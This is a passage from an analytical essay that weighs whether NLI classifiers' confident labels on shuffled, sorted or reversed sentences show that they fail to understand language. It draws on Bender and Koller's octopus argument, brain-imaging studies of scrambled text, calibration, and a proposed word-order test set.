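Jacobsen and colleagues largely blame cross-entropy, the standard training objective. Training with it leads a network to find features that predict the label, but doesn't push it to use every feature that matters. The same reasoning applies to NLI. If the words alone predict most of MNLI's labels, training does little to make a classifier use their order as well.

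Gupta and colleagues want language systems to ignore small changes but reject large, destructive ones. These aims may conflict. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, which Gupta and colleagues cite, reports that image classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely to miss changes that altered the correct label.

The argument from invalid inputs is also weaker for text than for images. When a picture is altered to show a different object, it has a new correct label, so a classifier that keeps the old one is clearly wrong. But a hypothesis whose words have been sorted has no correct label, so $o(x^*)$ is undefined and the old label is wrong only if "no label" counts as an answer. The closest text equivalent of the altered picture is a readable sentence with its subject and object swapped, as in the HANS test.

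### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue on theoretical grounds that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They distinguish linguistic form, such as marks on a page, from communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve and concerns something outside language. Meaning is then a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

between expressions $e$ in $E$ and the intents $i$ in $I$ that they can evoke. Understanding an expression means retrieving the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on it has too little information to learn how they relate to intents.

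Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In their example, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns from statistical patterns how B tends to reply, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can keep up small talk, but when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help because it has never connected the words to sticks or bears.

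If Bender and Koller are right, nobody should expect a language model to understand text, however it treats nonsense. But the experiments with jumbled sentences add little support to their argument. The octopus in their thought experiment is very good at spotting patterns, so it would notice at once if a message had its words in alphabetical order. It could reject every jumbled message without understanding any of the normal ones.

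Their argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. A fine-tuned classifier has also learned from labels that people chose based on what the sentences meant, though it is a separate question whether such labels provide enough of a link to the world. The underlying claim is disputed, and *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the debate to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

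Bender and Koller's account of listeners even gives a reason to doubt step 4. They stress that people actively work out what a speaker meant. A listener who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" takes "China trips" to mean people who have recently been to China. If understanding means retrieving the speaker's intent, someone who works out what a scrambled message was meant to convey has understood it.

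### How people read scrambled sentences

The strongest objection to the argument is that a scrambled sentence may still convey its meaning. Sinha and colleagues expected people to struggle with such sentences, partly because of the sentence superiority effect, in which people identify and remember words more easily in a normal sentence than in a scrambled one. This effect shows that word order helps readers, but not that they need it to understand a sentence.

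Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, measured how the brain responds to scrambled sentences. They showed 47 people in a brain scanner twelve-word sentences, one word at a time. They scrambled sentences by making up to seven random swaps between neighboring words. One sentence became "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts". Brain areas specialized for language responded as strongly to these scrambled sentences as to normal ones.

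In another condition, Mollica and colleagues moved related words as far apart as possible. "Larger firms and international companies tended to offer the biggest pay rises" became "larger international tended biggest rises and the to firms companies offer pay". The response in the language areas then fell to about the level for a list of unconnected words. The researchers conclude that these areas mainly combine nearby words into larger meanings, and can do so even when the words are not in grammatical order.

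In the preprint *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation. They suspected that readers repair lightly scrambled sentences as they go. To test this, they revealed sentences one word at a time and let people rearrange the words after each step. People could make sentences in which neighboring words had been swapped much more grammatical, but they had far more trouble with sentences whose related words were far apart and with sentences presented backwards.

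Each word in a backward sentence keeps the same neighbors, so if the brain's language areas only combined nearby words, backward sentences should produce a full response. In 21 people, they produced about 67% of the response to normal sentences, while grammatical sentences that made no sense produced about 97%. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the language areas respond fully only when a reader can work out the grammatical structure, either directly or after a repair.

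These findings weaken the objection, because the scrambling in the NLI experiments is more like the kinds people could not easily repair. Shuffle separates all neighboring words, and alphabetical sorting orders words without regard to which belong together. Reverse is the same as Kauf and colleagues' backward condition, which people found hard to repair. Yet RoBERTa kept its label for 76.9% of the reversed MNLI hypotheses, almost as many as for the sorted ones.

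The comparison is only rough, however. A strong response in the language areas does not measure understanding, as the 97% for nonsensical sentences shows. People in the scanner also saw each word for half a second or less, while someone labeling an NLI pair can reread it. With more time, people might recover more, and one of the NLI experts tested by Sinha and colleagues did label shuffled pairs well above chance. There is also evidence that a program can often restore much of a shuffled sentence's order from its words. The objection is therefore right that scrambled text can contain something to understand, but it does not show that classifiers recover the original meaning.

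The brain study also shows that readers can notice that a sentence is broken and still process it much like a normal one. When Mollica and colleagues asked another group to rate the sentences from 1 (unnatural) to 7 (natural), a single swap lowered the average rating by 2.0 points and seven swaps by about 4.3. Yet the language areas responded just as strongly to these sentences as to normal ones, and people in the scanner remembered the words equally well. A classifier that outputs only an NLI label has no separate way to indicate that it has detected broken text.

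### Whether the classifier could have refused

A classifier without an "invalid" label has to choose "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Labeling a jumbled hypothesis "entailment" does not prove that it processed the words as a sentence. The crowd workers who labeled such pairs for Gupta and colleagues also had to guess.

Gupta and colleagues could reply that the classifier was able to spread its probability evenly across the labels but was highly confident instead. They argue that a reliable model should have low confidence when it has no good basis for an answer.

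It is reasonable to require a program that people depend on to be unsure about meaningless text, but failing to meet this requirement doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. Ordinary training never taught the classifier when to be unsure, and even a person who understands a language well can be too sure of a guess. We don't know how sure people would be about jumbled pairs, because Gupta and colleagues report only which labels the crowd workers chose, not how certain they were.

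Training with an "invalid" label taught RoBERTa to catch nearly all invalid MNLI inputs, but made it slightly worse at inference on valid ones, the task that was supposed to require understanding. This shows that detecting nonsense and drawing inferences from normal sentences are separate abilities, so a classifier's confidence on nonsense is not good evidence that it doesn't understand normal sentences.

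### Whether jumbled text reveals how a classifier treats normal text

A program could analyze the grammar of every normal sentence correctly and base its label on the result, but guess from individual words and report 95% confidence when the analysis fails. It would do as badly as RoBERTa on sorted hypotheses, even though all its labels for normal sentences depended on their structure. Step 5 is false for this program, so the conclusion about normal text does not follow.

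A model that used grammar on the original sentences and guessed from the words on the sorted ones would also often give both the same label, because two methods that are usually right will usually agree. Suppose the grammatical method is right on 87% of pairs, the word-based guess is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right on 61% of pairs and wrong on about 4%. With two wrong labels to choose from, they would pick the same one about half the time, so they would agree on about 63% of all pairs. They would agree more often if they tended to be wrong on the same pairs. RoBERTa gives the same label before and after sorting on 79% of pairs, which favors a shared process, but 79% is much closer to 63% than to the 33% expected from random guessing.

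RoBERTa probably does not contain two such neatly separated methods. The example shows only that evidence for step 5 has to come from normal text, where the findings are mixed. Tests on the readable sentences in HANS showed a strong reliance on word overlap. But Srikanth and Rudinger found that RoBERTa usually changed its label correctly when they edited the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger also compared RoBERTa-base classifiers trained on SNLI with and without the premises. The classifier trained only on hypotheses was 70% accurate, while the one trained on both texts was 91% accurate and generally more confident in the correct label. The researchers compare this to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating, who has to cheat to do well without the premises but may still learn to do the task properly with them.

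Gupta and colleagues could fairly answer that understanding ought to carry over to unfamiliar input, since a person who knows English can see that something is wrong with an alphabetized sentence without being trained on such sentences. This comparison shows that people have an ability that these classifiers do not display, but the classifiers may still have some of the abilities that people use to interpret normal sentences.

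### What follows if the benchmark does not require word order

Classifiers trained on shuffled MNLI pairs lose only about three points of accuracy on normal ones. The problem could therefore be the benchmark, which may require little knowledge of grammar. A model that does well on it without using grammar may still understand grammar.

A high score on the benchmark is not evidence that a model knows grammar. Sinha and colleagues argue similarly that if models understood language as well as their scores suggest, they should be sensitive to word order. The models were less sensitive than expected, so the scores overstate what they can do. This undermines the popular argument that high scores show understanding, but it doesn't prove that the models lack understanding.

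How often NLI requires sentence structure is hard to measure. Sinha and colleagues cite an early annotation project on another NLI dataset, in which syntactic information alone was enough to label roughly a third of the pairs. But the words alone might also have been enough for many of those pairs, so the figure doesn't show how often structure is necessary.

The shuffled-training results support a weaker claim than that the models do not understand text. Gupta and colleagues qualify their conclusion about the models' evidence by adding "or at least, the kind of evidence a human would use". A classifier can rely on different evidence from a person and still have good evidence, as when it infers "animal" from "dog" without regard to word order.

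### Three claims that need different evidence

Poor calibration on unfamiliar text, reliance on word cues in normal text, and failure to understand language are three different problems, though critics of these models often treat them as one. A model could have either of the first two without the other. The imagined program with a good grammar and a bad fallback is overconfident on jumbled text but uses no shortcuts on normal text. A classifier that adds up word weights relies on word cues, but it could be well calibrated everywhere if someone fitted its probabilities to enough different kinds of text.

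The experiments on invalid inputs bear most directly on confidence. RoBERTa's average confidence hardly fell when its input became unreadable, which is a serious fault in a program that may receive garbled documents. But this is a calibration error only if the original labels are still treated as correct. Newer language models should be considered separately, because the studies of their confidence described above mostly used questions that made sense.

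Tests on readable text are much better evidence than word salad for the claim that the models rely on word cues. HANS and the tests with random premises support this claim, but the tests with edited premises show that the cues do not always determine the label. RoBERTa-large also loses accuracy on shuffled pairs, so it is not merely counting words. The most defensible version of the claim is that classifiers trained on MNLI rely too much on word cues, to a degree that varies with the model and the kind of sentence.

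Whether these results show that the models do not understand text depends on what "understand" means. If it means connecting words to things in the world, as Bender and Koller hold, neither the failures on jumbled text nor the successes on edited premises settle the question. If it means drawing the right conclusions from a sentence's structure, failures on readable sentences are much stronger evidence against a classifier than confident labels for jumbled text. Understanding in this second sense can also be partial. A classifier might handle negation well but confuse who did what to whom, and a yes-or-no answer about whether it understands would hide that difference.

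### Pairs in which only word order decides the label

The best test of whether a classifier relies on word cues in normal text would use well-formed sentences that contain the same words but require different labels. Here is an example, which assumes that both sentences describe the same arrivals:

| Premise | Hypothesis: John arrived after Sam. | Hypothesis: Sam arrived after John. |
|---|---|---|
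| Sam arrived before John. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| John arrived before Sam. | Contradiction | Entailment |

The words in the premise are the same in all four pairs, and so are the words in the hypothesis. A classifier that ignores word order therefore gives all four pairs the same probabilities and gets at most two right. A classifier given only the hypothesis also gets at most two right, because each hypothesis appears once with each label. Word overlap does not help either, because every pair has the same number of shared words.

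The fairest score is the share of such sets in which a classifier labels all four pairs correctly. Ignoring either word order or the premise gives a score of zero. Guessing among three labels gives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{81} \approx 1.2\%$$

HANS contains similar pairs, but McCoy and colleagues scored each pair separately, so a classifier that always outputs entailment gets half of them right.

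The sentences should describe events that are equally plausible in either order. A classifier could guess who bit whom in "The dog bit the man" from knowledge of the world. The test should also cover many constructions, such as comparisons, passives and sentences with two objects, so that a classifier can't pass by learning one rule about "before" and "after". Some of these constructions should not appear in the training pairs.

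The same sets could distinguish reliance on word cues from overconfidence on unfamiliar text. Sorted alphabetically, both premises become "arrived before John Sam" and both hypotheses become "after arrived John Sam". Even someone skilled at restoring word order could not work out the original label from these words. A classifier that labels the normal pairs correctly but is still 95% confident on the sorted version uses word order when it is available, but is overconfident on the sorted text. A classifier that gives all four normal pairs the same label with 95% confidence is relying on something other than their word order. It can be right on at most half of them, so its confidence is also at least 45 percentage points too high on readable text.

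A classifier trained on MNLI may fail this test because too few of its training pairs required it to use word order. Failure would therefore not show that the classifier cannot learn to use word order. RoBERTa scored well on PAWS, and BERT on HANS, after training on pairs similar to those in the tests.
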